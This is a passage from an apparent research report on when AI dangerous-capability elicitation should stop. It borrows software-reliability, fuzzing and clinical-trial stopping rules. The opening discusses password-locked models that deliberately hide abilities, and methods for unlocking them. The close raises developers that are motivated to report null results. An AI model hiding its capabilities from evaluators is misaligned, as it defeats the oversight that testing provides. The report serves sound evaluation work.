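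Both of these 2026 methods compare the model's internal activity when it is hiding the ability with its activity when it is not. Le and colleagues needed only two to five such pairs, but for a password-locked model they used the password to get them. Evaluators who have never seen the capability in a model may have no honest performance to compare with. The direction in the model's activity that undid one kind of hiding also failed to undo others. For now, these methods are useful alongside fine-tuning but can't replace it.

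The experiments may also overstate how well fine-tuning works. Greenblatt and colleagues first trained their models to do the tasks well and then hid the ability, which may have made it unusually easy to bring back. In a small experiment with models that had the lock from the start of training, unlocking took two to four times as much data. The researchers also did not try to make their locks resist clever prompts, so their results are a poor guide to how well prompting works.

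### What this means for a budget

None of these experiments tested scaffolding, so fine-tuning's success in them is not a good reason to cut the scaffolding budget. Fine-tuning can bring out an ability that the model has but doesn't show, while a scaffold can provide something the model lacks, such as a debugger or a way to keep notes during a long task. A locked model that answers questions in one go doesn't need either of these tools. The differences between scaffolds on GAIA are better evidence of how much scaffolding can matter.

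A sensible team would try prompts first, because they take little effort and are sometimes enough, but would start on scaffolds and fine-tuning while the prompts were still improving. It would fine-tune on a few excellent examples instead of many mediocre ones. It might spend 10% of its budget on prompts, 30% on scaffolds and 30% on fine-tuning, and keep the last 30% for combinations and for whichever method is still improving. No formula gives these percentages, and a team with good evidence from similar models should change them. But setting a minimum share for each method helps keep the team from dropping one that improves slowly at first, and holding some of the budget back lets it act on what it learns.

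## Can the rules for releasing software be used?

However a team divides its budget, it has to decide when to stop testing. Software engineers have studied a similar decision since the 1970s. They expect a new program to contain faults and know that testing will find only some of them, so they have to decide when to release the program with the rest still in it.

### Predicting how many faults remain

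A reliability growth model predicts a program's future failures from the times at which testers found earlier ones. One of the simplest comes from Goel and Okumoto (1979), in *Time-Dependent Error-Detection Rate Model for Software Reliability and Other Performance Measures*. Suppose a program starts with a faults on average, and testers find each remaining fault at the same rate, b per week. They then find faults quickly at first and more slowly as fewer remain. If m(t) is the expected number found by week t,

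dm/dt = b(a − m)

and the solution is

m(t) = a(1 − exp(−bt))

With 20 faults and a rate of 0.1 per week, testers can expect to find 12.6 faults in the first ten weeks, 17.3 in 20 weeks and 19 in 30 weeks. In practice they don't know the total number of faults or the rate, so they estimate both by fitting the curve to the faults found so far. A flattening curve is better evidence than a plateau in elicitation scores, because each of the 19 discoveries adds information about how quickly faults turn up.

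### The release date with the lowest cost

Huang and Lyu (2005), in *Optimal Release Time for Software Systems Considering Cost, Testing-Effort, and Test Efficiency*, credit Okumoto and Goel with first treating the release date as a question of costs, in 1980. Let c₁ be the cost of fixing a fault during testing, c₂ the cost of fixing it after release (usually about ten times as much) and c₃ the cost of a week of testing. A company that releases at time T can expect to pay

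C(T) = c₁m(T) + c₂[a − m(T)] + c₃T

Another week of testing is worthwhile as long as finding faults early saves more than the week costs. At the best release time the two are equal:

(c₂ − c₁) × ab × exp(−bT) = c₃

Solving for T gives

T = (1/b) ln[ab(c₂ − c₁)/c₃]

If ab(c₂ − c₁) is no more than c₃, the company should release the program at once.

Suppose that a is 20, b is 0.1 per week, finding a fault before release saves 100, and a week of testing costs 10. Then T = 10 × ln 20, or about 30 weeks, and one fault is likely to remain. The testing costs 300 and the remaining fault adds 100, for a total of 400 on top of what the company would pay to fix every fault before release. Releasing after 20 weeks would bring the total to 471, and releasing after 40 would bring it to 437, so a mistake of ten weeks is not very serious.

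The expected number of faults left at the best release time is c₃/[b(c₂ − c₁)], which does not depend on a. If the program started with 40 faults instead of 20, the company would test for seven more weeks and still release it with one fault.

The formula assumes that all faults are equally easy to find. Yamada, Narihisa and Ohtera (1986), in *Nonhomogeneous software error detection rate model*, allowed for two kinds. They fitted their model to 26 failures from a real project, assuming that 90% of the faults were easy to find, and estimated that the other 10% were about six times as hard. With the costs they chose, the cheapest release date was day 420. By their estimate, about five faults would remain then, nearly half of them hard to find. Requiring a 90% chance that the program would run for ten days without failing moved the release to day 520.

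### Stopping according to the number found

Dalal and Mallows (1988) turned the release date into a decision that testers revise as faults come in. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016), a short note that shares their paper's title, explains the rule. Testers should stop as soon as

(f/c) × (exp(μt) − 1)/μ ≥ k

where f is the cost of testing per week, c is the saving from finding a fault before release, μ is the rate at which testers find each fault, and k is the number found so far. With the numbers from the example, this becomes exp(0.1t) − 1 ≥ k. A team that has found 19 faults stops at week 30, as before. A team that has found 39 continues until about week 37, and for longer if it finds more in the meantime. The testers still have to estimate μ, but they no longer need to know how many faults the program had at the start.

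In the note's simulation of a program with 1,250 bugs, the rule stops testing after 82 days, with 989 bugs found and an estimated 261 left, which is exactly the number remaining. It stops with so many left because finding a bug early is assumed to save only a fifth of a day's testing. But the simulation followed the model's own assumptions, so the result is weak evidence of how well the rule would work on real projects.

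If testers have found nothing, k is zero and under the rule they would stop immediately. Testers shouldn't apply it in this case, because its derivation assumes a fairly large number of faults. This is a serious gap for evaluators, who most need a rule when a campaign finds nothing.

A follow-up, *Some Graphical Aids for Deciding When to Stop Testing Software* (1990), accounts for business lost during continued testing and the dissatisfaction of customers who receive a faulty program. Dalal and McIntosh (1994), in *When to stop testing for large software systems with changing code*, dealt with programs that change during testing and called the assumption that the code stays frozen "common and usually unwarranted".

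### How well the models predict

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reported that no growth model was accurate in every case, and that nobody could tell in advance which one would suit a particular project. Engineers could instead apply several models to the same project, compare each one's earlier forecasts with what happened next, and trust those that had been accurate. The resulting predictions were often accurate for modest levels of reliability, provided the test inputs resembled those the program would receive in use.

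*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on methods for predicting reliability because the available ones "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

The number of faults that testers miss can also vary a lot. Huang and Lyu describe a database program from which testers removed 328 faults in 19 weeks, out of 358 that eventually came to light. In a command-and-control system, testers removed 136 faults in 21 weeks, but 188 were known after three and a half years. Testers missed 8% of the known faults in the first program and 28% in the second.

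### Counting what has appeared only once

A later approach comes from fuzzing, a kind of automated testing in which a tool called a fuzzer runs a program on millions of partly random inputs and watches for crashes. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, compares this to an ecologist sampling insects in a rainforest. Each input is an insect, and each path that an input can take through the program's code is a species. Ecologists have long had ways to estimate how many species they have yet to see, and the simplest is the Good-Turing estimate:

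chance that the next test finds something new ≈ f₁/n

Here n is the number of tests so far and f₁ is the number of species that have appeared exactly once. This works because, if any given test had come last, it would have found something new only if no other test had found the same species. That is true of f₁ of the n tests.

Böhme ran a popular fuzzer called AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a program library that many browsers use to read images.

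| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input finds a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Expected wait for a new path | 1.5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |

An engineer who looked only at the time since the last discovery would have been more inclined to stop at 12 hours than at 24, although there was more reason to stop at 24. Böhme found that this measure could change by a factor of up to 10,000 within seconds. A patience rule relies on the same kind of measure. So does an example policy in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (2024), which is to stop when a fuzzer covers fewer than ten new branches of code in 15 minutes. That policy is probably steadier, since it counts several discoveries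 instead of timing one.

The Good-Turing estimate is useful even when the fuzzer has found no crashes. An input that crashed the program would count as a new species, so the chance that the next input causes a crash can't be higher than the chance that it finds a new species. Evaluators want a similar upper bound from a null result. But this bound covers only the inputs that this fuzzer could generate from its starting files, just as the rule of three covers only the method that evaluators repeated.

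### When the search learns from its results

AFL keeps any input that reaches new code and makes further changes to it. Its chance of finding a particular error therefore rises during the campaign, whereas the Good-Turing estimate assumes it stays the same. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the usual estimates substantially understate the risk for fuzzers like this. An engineer who stopped when the estimate fell below the permitted level might have needed a campaign orders of magnitude longer to bring the actual risk that low.

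The libjpeg-turbo figures show a milder version of the problem. After 24 hours, a related formula that also uses the number of paths seen exactly twice gave an estimate of about 107 paths still to be found. AFL found roughly 300 more during the rest of the week.

The estimate can also be too high when one test reveals many things at once. Lee and Böhme (2025) give an example in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*. After 99 runs of a program, there are four pieces of code that only one run has reached. The hundredth run enters a long, rarely used branch, and the number of such pieces jumps to 1,021. Dividing by 100 gives an estimate of 10.21, even though a probability cannot exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one piece of code seen only once, which gives 3/100. On eight benchmark programs, engineers who relied on the older estimate would have wasted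 seven times as much testing time as with the new one.

Researchers still disagree about when a fuzzing campaign should end. One recent proposal is to wait until the number of things seen exactly once has fallen to the number seen exactly twice, since the effects of the fuzzer's learning should have faded by then. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to test this idea on real programs and on artificial ones where the amount of code a fuzzer can reach is known.

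Elicitation teams also learn from their results, probably in larger steps than AFL does. Their estimates will understate the remaining risk if they have the same bias.

### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

Some software must be more reliable than any feasible amount of testing could show. A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

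In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated that testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure in a system that has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

Growth models do not solve this problem. Butler and Finelli fitted one to a program from which testers had removed six bugs, and it predicted that they would have to remove 23 in total to reach the target. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Even this estimate assumes that the trend over the first six bugs continues through the next 17.

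Littlewood and Strigini approached the question from the other side and asked what a long period without failures shows. For an observer who starts with no relevant knowledge, the chance that a program which has run for t₀ hours without failing will run for another t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000. The chance of a failure in the next t hours, t/(t₀ + t), has the same form as the chance of a new best score in the record model, m/(n + m). Unless observers already have good reason to trust the program, they must test it for a billion hours to have an even chance of a billion more without failure. Littlewood and Strigini considered whether formal proofs, good engineering practice and the record of similar products could provide such a reason, and concluded that even together they were not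 enough.

Extra testing also yields less and less. In one command-and-control system, the estimated time to the next failure was 289 time units after testers had fixed 40 faults and 1,054 after they had fixed 130. The estimate rose less than fourfold, but this took almost 12 times as much testing. Testers first find the faults that cause frequent failures, so the remaining ones cause failures less often, and fixing one of them improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

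Evaluators often have an easier target. Suppose attackers will make 10,000 attempts with the same method the evaluators used. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, the evaluators would need 190,000 failed attempts in a row to be 95% sure that none of the attackers' attempts will succeed. At AISI's average of around $10 per run, this testing would cost $1.9 million, which a large developer can afford. If attackers made ten million attempts, the testing would cost $1.9 billion.

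However, the attackers may use a different method, and repeating the test won't help with that, no matter how many times it is done. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, describe a similar change in software testing in the 20 years since their original paper. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about whether the test equipment and the marking of results could be trusted had become more important. They thought their basic message still held, but said some readers had wrongly assumed that it set a numerical limit for all systems.

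### From faults to capabilities

The parts of the release problem correspond to parts of elicitation, some more closely than others.

| Software testing | Elicitation | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| A fault | The dangerous capability | Poor: programs have many faults, while evaluators look for one decisive success |
| An hour of testing | An attempt | Good when the team repeats one method, poor when it changes methods |
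| Repairing a fault | Adding precautions | Partial: precautions may fail, and a developer cannot recall a model it has published |
| Cost of a fault after release | Loss from a missed capability | Same place in the formula, but much harder to estimate |
| Typical use | What users and attackers will try | Poor: attackers look for whatever works |

The release formula works surprisingly well for a single capability. In the earlier worked example, the chance that the model has the capability, a, is 0.1. Each campaign misses the capability 40% of the time, so b is −ln 0.4, or 0.92 per campaign. With the same costs of 6 and 1,000, the formula gives a stopping time of 2.98 campaigns, compared with three from the full calculation.

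The agreement shows that the economic reasoning carries over, but the developer had to supply a and b itself. Software testers estimate both from the faults they find, and the growth models depend on those estimates. A team that has found nothing has no curve to fit, so it must estimate a from the record of similar models and b from positive controls. With those estimates, it can do the decision calculation directly and gains little from a growth model.

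A deeper problem is that models have no stable pattern of use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's measured reliability applies only to the test conditions, and that engineers had no way to convert it into a figure for other conditions. Ordinary software may at least run under similar conditions for years. A fault that appears once in 5,000 years hardly matters in normal use, but an attacker who discovers what triggers it can trigger it every day. People who want to misuse a model will likewise reuse and share the rare prompt that works.

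New techniques can also appear after release. In the growth model, this means some capabilities have a discovery rate of zero during testing and a higher one later. More testing with the existing methods can't find them, so the loss they cause is the same whatever the release date, and the formula gives the same date whether they exist or not. A developer that relied on the formula would test for a sensible length of time but underestimate the danger of releasing the AI model at all.

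Huang and Lyu's model allows for new tools that arrive before release. A tool is worth buying if finding the additional faults saves more than the tool costs. Evaluators can use the same test for a new scaffold if they know from earlier models how often it reveals something that older scaffolds missed.

### What evaluators can borrow

Within elicitation, growth models are much better suited to finding flaws in the test itself, such as a bug that cuts off the model's instructions. There are usually many such flaws, the team finds them one by one, and fixing one removes it. Suppose a team finds 12 in the first week, six in the second and three in the third. If the number keeps halving, about three remain. This estimate would be useful in a report, although it is evidence that the test works, not that the model lacks the capability. Each new scaffold brings new flaws, so the team has to restart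 the count.

Evaluators could also apply the Good-Turing estimate to transcripts. Suppose a model fails a hacking task 400 times with one scaffold, and a reader sorts its approaches into types. If six runs each contain a type of approach that appears in no other run, the chance that the next run contains a new type is about 6/400, or 1.5%. A successful attack would count as new, so the chance that the next run succeeds is at most about 1.5%. The estimate counts runs instead of approaches, as Lee and Böhme recommend, because one long run may contain several new approaches.

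A weakness of this method is that a person or another model has to decide whether two approaches to hacking a server are the same. Fuzzing mostly avoids this problem because software can automatically record which path an input took. Finer categories produce more approaches seen only once, and therefore a higher estimate, so the team should set the categories before it reads the transcripts. It should also never combine runs from before and after a change of scaffold.

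If new types of failure keep appearing, much of the model's behaviour is still unseen, by the reasoning behind Good-Turing. A team that stops under METR's top-five rule while new types are still appearing could report how often they appeared, so that readers can judge whether the safety margin is wide enough.

Böhme and Lee tested their estimates on ordinary programs, and their error rates may not hold for AI agents. An evaluator could check this on a positive control by calculating the estimate from the first half of a campaign and comparing it with the number of new approaches found in the second half. Littlewood and Strigini's advice to judge each statistical model by its past forecasts also applies here. A developer that has kept transcripts of earlier campaigns could start checking the estimates without running new tests.

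## Can the rules for stopping clinical trials early be used?

Software testers have little guidance on when to stop a search that has found nothing, but medical statisticians have more because they often have to decide whether to continue a trial of a drug that doesn't seem to be working.

### Wald's test

Much of the theory goes back to Abraham Wald, who published the sequential probability ratio test in 1945. It chooses between two hypotheses by means of the likelihood ratio, which the tester updates after every observation. The test ends when the ratio crosses one of two boundaries. If α is the acceptable chance of choosing the first hypothesis when the second is true, and β is the acceptable chance of the opposite mistake, the boundaries are approximately:

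choose the first hypothesis when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α

choose the second when it falls to β/(1 − α)

Suppose a drug helps either 60% of patients or 40%, and doctors accept a 5% chance of mistaking either rate for the other. The trial then stops when the likelihood ratio reaches 19 or 1/19. Each patient who recovers multiplies the ratio by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each one who doesn't divides it by 1.5. The ratio is about 17 when recoveries lead by seven and 26 when they lead by eight, so the trial ends when either outcome is eight ahead. This takes 37 patients on average and gives the wrong answer 3.8% of the time. A trial of fixed size would need just under 80 patients to be as accurate. If the drug actually helps 50% of patients, which neither hypothesis allows for, the test takes 64 patients on average and sometimes many more.

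The test becomes simple for a search that either finds a capability or doesn't. One genuine success shows that the capability exists, so only the lower boundary is needed. If evaluators discard false successes, α is zero and the boundary is just β. Each failed campaign with a detection probability of 0.6 multiplies the ratio by 0.4. Three such failures leave a 6.4% chance of missing a capability and four leave 2.6%, so a team that wants to keep the chance below 5% needs four.

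### What repeated looks do

Researchers examine the results of most trials only a few times, at interim analyses or "looks". A single significance test at the 5% level finds an effect in 5% of trials of a useless drug. The results fluctuate as patients join, so each extra look is another chance to find an effect that doesn't exist. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 that five looks raise the false positive rate to about 14%.

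If researchers look at a trial's data ten times and use a 5% significance threshold each time, the overall chance of a false positive is nearly 20%. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) describes the two-page note in which McPherson explained this problem to doctors and gave a remedy. If researchers instead use a threshold of 1.07% at each of the ten looks, the overall error rate returns to 5%.

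Stuart Pocock developed this approach, with the same strict threshold at every look. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a threshold that is extremely strict at first and close to the usual 5% at the end. For five equally spaced looks, the figures are:

| Look | Error rate so far with no correction | Pocock threshold | O'Brien-Fleming threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
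| 2 | 8.3% | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 10.7% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 12.6% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 1.6% | 4.1% |

Both methods originally required researchers to fix the number and spacing of looks. Gordon Lan and David DeMets removed this restriction in 1983. Their method has researchers decide in advance how much of the 5% they may use up by the time any share of the data is in, such as 0.3 percentage points by the halfway mark. A committee can then meet a month late without invalidating the trial. According to Gluud and Thorlund, most trial statisticians had come to favour cautious boundaries like O'Brien and Fleming's by the late 1990s or early 2000s.

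Evaluators have the same problem when they rerun a test until the score is clearly below a danger threshold. Suppose a model's true score is exactly at the threshold, and the team checks the results up to five times, stopping as soon as the whole 95% confidence interval is below the threshold. The team will wrongly clear the model about 7% of the time, compared with 2.5% if it checks only once. This is why METR's protocol requires a correction for repeated looks.

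When a team is looking for a single success, checking after each campaign adds no error, as long as the team clears the model only after it has run every planned campaign and all of them have failed.

### Stopping for futility

Researchers can also stop a trial because it is going badly. They set a futility boundary in advance, and interim results below it suggest that success is too unlikely to justify continuing. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) describes the ideal boundary as one that usually stops a trial when the treatment has no effect and rarely stops it when the treatment works.

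Many boundaries use conditional power, the chance that the trial will succeed given the results so far and an assumed effect in the remaining data. Statisticians summarise the results as a z-score, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A trial typically succeeds if its final z is at least 1.96. If a fraction t of the data is in and the interim score is z, then

expected final z = z√t + θ(1 − t)

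conditional power = Φ((expected final z − 1.96)/√(1 − t))

Here θ is the z-score that a complete trial would reach on average if the assumed effect were real, and Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. The term z√t is the contribution of the data collected so far, and θ(1 − t) is the expected contribution of the remaining data.

Suppose a trial is halfway through and z is 0.5. Its designers gave it 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of success if the drug works as well as they planned, so θ is 2.8 under the planned effect. If the current trend continues instead, θ is 0.5/√0.5, or 0.71.

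| Assumption about the remaining data | Expected final z | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| The drug has no effect | 0.35 | 1% |
| The current trend continues | 0.71 | 4% |
| Average over all plausible effects (predictive power) | 0.71 | 11% |
| The planned effect is real | 1.75 | 39% |

Thresholds between 10% and 30% are common. With a threshold of 20%, the same data imply that the trial should stop if researchers assume the current trend will hold, but continue if they assume the planned effect.

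Neither assumption is reliable. *Challenges in Implementing Futility Schemes, with Reference to Aducanumab* (Gallo and Roychoudhury, 2023) calls the planned effect optimistic when interim results are weak, since those results suggest that it is wrong. But the interim trend is imprecise. In the paper's example, a trial has 90% power to detect a benefit of 10 units. Halfway through, the 95% confidence interval is about 17 units wide, so an interim estimate of 5 is compatible with both no benefit and the full 10 units.

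Predictive power averages conditional power over many possible effects, with more weight on those that fit the data, so nobody has to choose a single effect. The 11% in the table is based on the assumption that every effect was equally plausible before the trial. *Using Bayesian statistics in confirmatory clinical trials in the regulatory setting* explains that this measure mixes frequentist and Bayesian statistics, and that companies now seem to prefer a fully Bayesian version, called predictive probability, in submissions to regulators.

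Some boundaries instead use the interim p-value, which is the chance of results at least this good if the drug does nothing. *Choice of futility boundaries for group sequential designs with two endpoints* contrasts a strict rule, which stops the trial if the one-sided p-value is above 0.2, with a liberal one, which stops it only above 0.8. In a trial with 80% power and one interim analysis at the halfway point, the strict rule would stop 80% of trials of useless drugs, but also 13% of trials of drugs that work as planned. The liberal rule would stop 20% of trials of useless drugs and 0.2% of trials of drugs that work as planned. *Optimal futility stopping boundaries for binary endpoints* notes that no boundary can be best at both stopping trials of useless drugs and continuing trials of working ones. But designers can cap the chance of wrongly stopping a trial, then choose the boundary that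 stops the largest share of trials of useless drugs.

Beta spending applies Lan and DeMets's idea to false negatives. If designers accept a 20% chance of missing a drug that works, they might allot 5 percentage points to the first look, 5 to the second and 10 to the final analysis.

Futility boundaries can be binding or non-binding. If a boundary is binding, the researchers must stop the trial when results cross it. This ends some trials of useless drugs that would otherwise have succeeded by luck, so the designers can make the final test for success slightly easier. If the researchers continue anyway, too many useless drugs will pass the easier test. If the boundary is non-binding, the designers don't make the final test easier, so the researchers can continue even when results cross the boundary.

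### A disputed stop

In March 2019, Biogen and its partner Eisai announced that they were stopping two large trials of aducanumab, a drug for early Alzheimer's disease, after an independent committee found that the trials were unlikely to succeed (Biogen, 2019).

The trials, called ENGAGE and EMERGE, were essentially identical and had enrolled 3,285 patients in 20 countries. According to Gallo and Roychoudhury, the committee saw that patients on the high dose had declined 18% less than those on placebo in EMERGE, but 15% more in ENGAGE. The plan was to average the two results, assume that this pooled effect would hold for the rest of both trials, and consider a trial futile if its conditional power was below 20%. Conditional power was 0% for ENGAGE and 12% for EMERGE.

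The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later asked for the same calculation using each trial's own results. ENGAGE stayed at 0%, but EMERGE rose to 59%. Data that arrived up to the announcement were also better, with a 22% advantage in EMERGE and a 2% disadvantage in ENGAGE. A rule change during the trials had let more patients reach a higher dose, and it affected more patients in EMERGE than in ENGAGE. In June 2019 the FDA told Biogen that it would have been more appropriate not to declare futility.

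The averaging was reasonable if the drug worked equally well in both trials. For trials with 90% power, Gallo and Roychoudhury calculate that the 20% rule would wrongly flag an effective drug 9.2% of the time if each trial relied only on its own results. Pooling two trials in which the drug works equally well cuts this to 4.6% for each trial. But if the drug works in only one of the trials, the chance of wrongly flagging the trial where it works rises to 17%.

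The FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021, amid controversy. Knopman, Jones and Greicius (2021), in *Failure to demonstrate efficacy of aducanumab*, argued that the trials had not shown that the drug worked. If they are right, stopping early may have done patients little harm. But the trials ended before they could settle whether the drug worked, and continuing EMERGE for even a few more months might have helped.

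Evaluators could easily make the same mistake. If they average the results of a promising fine-tuning campaign with those of a hopeless prompting campaign, they may conclude that the whole search is futile.

### What regulators ask for

In its 2019 guidance on trials whose design can change partway through, the FDA expects companies to specify before the trial begins the number and timing of interim analyses and the rule for acting on them. A monitoring committee may occasionally depart from the rule, but the plan should name the factors that might justify doing so.

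A newer draft guideline, *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), generally recommends non-binding futility rules, because the decision to stop may depend on safety or other outcomes that the rule leaves out. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards, endorsed the draft in June 2025, and FDA published it in the United States.

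Under the draft, the people who see interim results should come from outside the company, have no conflicts of interest and take no part in running the trial. One reason is that doctors and patients who learn that early results are weak may take this as proof that the drug doesn't work. Fewer patients then enrol, more drop out, and the final result becomes unreliable. Even a change in the size of the trial can reveal the interim result to someone who knows the rule behind it, so companies may put the details of that rule in a confidential document.

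Under the FDA draft, companies that stop a trial for success should also report two sets of results: those that led to the decision to stop, and those that include data that arrived afterward. Evaluators could do the same with runs that were still in progress when they stopped.

### A trial plan for elicitation

An elicitation plan modelled on a trial might work like this:

1. Before testing, the developer and an outside monitoring board agree on the largest acceptable chance of a missed capability, the maximum number of campaigns and the methods that each will use. They estimate the detection probability from positive controls.
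2. After each campaign, the board reads the transcripts and recalculates the chance that the model has the capability.
3. If a campaign finds the capability, the search ends and the developer takes precautions.
4. If the chance falls below the agreed limit, the board may accept a null result. The boundary is non-binding, so the board can still ask for another campaign.
5. If time or money runs out first, the developer takes precautions, as it would if a campaign had succeeded.

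Suppose the limit is 1% and, as in the earlier worked example, the model starts with a 10% chance of having the capability and each campaign has a detection probability of 0.6. The board may stop after three failures, which lower the chance to 0.7%. But suppose the transcripts show that the model's browser was broken throughout, and the board decides that each campaign had a detection probability of only 0.2. The chance is then 5.4%, so the board should have the browser fixed and order another campaign, even though a rule based only on the number of failures would have let the developer stop.

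The board also makes selective stopping harder for a developer that hopes to find nothing, but only if the board can order another campaign as well as read the results.

A team that knows three others have failed may expect to fail and give up sooner. Hiding interim results could prevent this, but it would also keep the team from learning from what the others tried, a drawback that hiding results doesn't have in a trial. A reasonable compromise would be for the board to tell the teams about any faults in the test but withhold the scores. It could also withhold the earlier teams' methods from at least one team, to reduce the chance that every team overlooks the same things.

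The usual futility thresholds would be a bad choice for this plan. Before testing starts, three campaigns have a 9.4% chance of finding the capability, since the model probably lacks it. A rule that stopped whenever the predictive probability was below 10% would therefore end the search before the first campaign. After one failure, the chance that either of the next two campaigns succeeds is 3.6%, though it is 84% if the model has the capability. In the earlier worked example with a loss ratio of 20, the second campaign was worth 25.5 after the first failed and cost 6, so it was well worth running even though it would probably fail too.

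### When a wrong stop releases something dangerous

Wrongly stopping a trial for futility deprives patients of a useful drug, but the same error in elicitation can lead a developer to release a dangerous capability without precautions. To avoid putting a bad product into use, trials usually limit the chance of declaring a useless drug effective to 2.5%, but they accept a 10% or 20% chance of missing a drug that works.

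Releasing a model after a null result is therefore more like approving a drug than abandoning one, and it should meet the stricter limit. Evaluators can reverse the burden of proof by starting from the hypothesis that the model has the capability and treating failed campaigns as evidence against it. If each campaign has a 0.6 probability of detecting the capability, two failures are enough for a team that accepts a 20% chance of missing it. A 2.5% limit requires five failures, because four leave a 2.56% chance.

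The early looks should then follow the rules for stopping a trial because the drug works. The FDA draft notes that these typically require highly persuasive results, and that the trial must have run long enough to provide information about safety. O'Brien and Fleming's boundaries are a better model than a 20% futility threshold because they make stopping hardest at the earliest looks.

Suppose a team plans five campaigns but may stop after two if the model looks hopeless. Without the early stop, the chance of missing a capability that is present is 1.0%. The chance rises to 8.5% if half the capable models whose capability isn't found in the first two campaigns look hopeless, and if looking hopeless is unrelated to whether later campaigns would succeed. A team should allow early stops only if it has shown on positive controls that later campaigns rarely succeed with models that look hopeless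 early on.

There is also less reason to stop elicitation early than to stop a trial early. Continuing a futile trial exposes patients to a treatment that doesn't help them and may harm them. Gallo and Roychoudhury think this can be unethical, but they consider formal futility analyses unnecessary in some trials, such as short ones. An elicitation campaign has no patients and may last only a month, and the developer can weigh its costs directly.

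Wrongly deciding to stop is less serious in elicitation than in a clinical trial, because a decision to end a trial is generally irrevocable. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can resume testing after release and add precautions if it finds something. It can't do this once it has published the model's weights.

### Attempts are not patients

Trial statistics rely on patients being roughly exchangeable, meaning that the order in which they join carries no information. If the first 500 patients are like the next 500, the first half of a trial is a fair guide to the second. AISI's optstop has the same requirement, with Pilditch specifying that observations within each group must be exchangeable and that test items must come in random order.

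Repeated runs of one setup can meet this condition, so group sequential boundaries work for them. Attempts in a search for a better method cannot meet it, because the team chooses each one in response to the last failure. After three failed campaigns, the "current trend" is zero successes, which gives a conditional power of zero. That figure applies only to repeating the same campaign under the same conditions, and the team is planning to do something else.

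Trials sometimes break the assumption too, as the aducanumab trials did when the dosing rules changed. Gallo and Roychoudhury list other causes, such as sicker patients enrolling first or doctors gaining experience with a complicated treatment. They regard such drift as a reason for caution about stopping, but in elicitation the whole purpose of the next attempt is to change the results.

Campaigns by separate teams are closer to exchangeable than the attempts within one campaign. But a developer might run only five campaigns, while the aducanumab trials had thousands of patients, and five failures are too few to estimate how much campaigns differ.

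A better stopping boundary can't correct a flawed test either. *Clinical trials with interim analyses* points out that a trial may be judged futile because its design was inadequate, not because the treatment is ineffective. Drug researchers who suspect this can run a better trial before anyone relies on the drug. But if all the elicitation campaigns had the same flaw, the developer may release the model before anyone suspects the flaw.

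### Tests that allow stopping at any time

A newer family of tests remains valid even if researchers never planned when to stop. These tests use e-values, which measure evidence against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, an e-value averages at most 1. It works like the money held by someone who starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis at fair odds. If the hypothesis is true, the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the betting continues. Researchers can therefore check after every observation and reject the hypothesis at the 5% level as soon as the e-value reaches 20.

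Wald's likelihood ratio is an e-value, and evaluators can use it for repeated runs. Suppose they want to reject the hypothesis that a model succeeds in at least 1% of runs, and they bet $1 that the true rate is 0.1%. Each failure multiplies their money by 0.999/0.99, and each success divides it by 10. They reach $20 after about 330 straight failures, slightly more than the 300 that the rule of three requires. But they can check the results as often as they like, and they can continue after a success, which adds about 250 to the number of failures required.

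For whole campaigns, the evaluators bet against the hypothesis that the model has the capability. If a campaign has detection probability q, a fair bet multiplies their money by 1/(1 − q) when the campaign fails and leaves them with nothing when it succeeds. If q is 0.6, each failure multiplies their money by 2.5, so four failures turn $1 into about $39.

Unlike a fixed plan, this method lets the team choose each campaign after seeing the result of the last. If the team runs campaigns with detection probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and all three fail, its money grows to 2 × 2.5 × 5, or $25. This is a valid rejection at the 5% level even if nobody had planned the third campaign when the first began. Another team could add a campaign months later and continue from the same total, which neither Pocock's method nor O'Brien and Fleming's would allow.

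The team must state each q before its campaign starts, and q must be no higher than the true chance of success given that the model has the capability and all the earlier campaigns failed. A shared blind spot makes this condition hard to meet. If there is a 5% chance that a blind spot hides the capability from every campaign, the fourth campaign's chance of success after three failures is 33% instead of 60%. With the correct figures, the total after four failures is $13.50 instead of $39, and it never reaches $20, however many campaigns fail.

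## What happens when the evaluator benefits from finding nothing?

A team that uses e-values can stop whenever it likes, but only if it honestly estimates each campaign's chance of success. A developer that wants to release its model has a reason to overstate that chance and to stop as soon as it has a null result to report.

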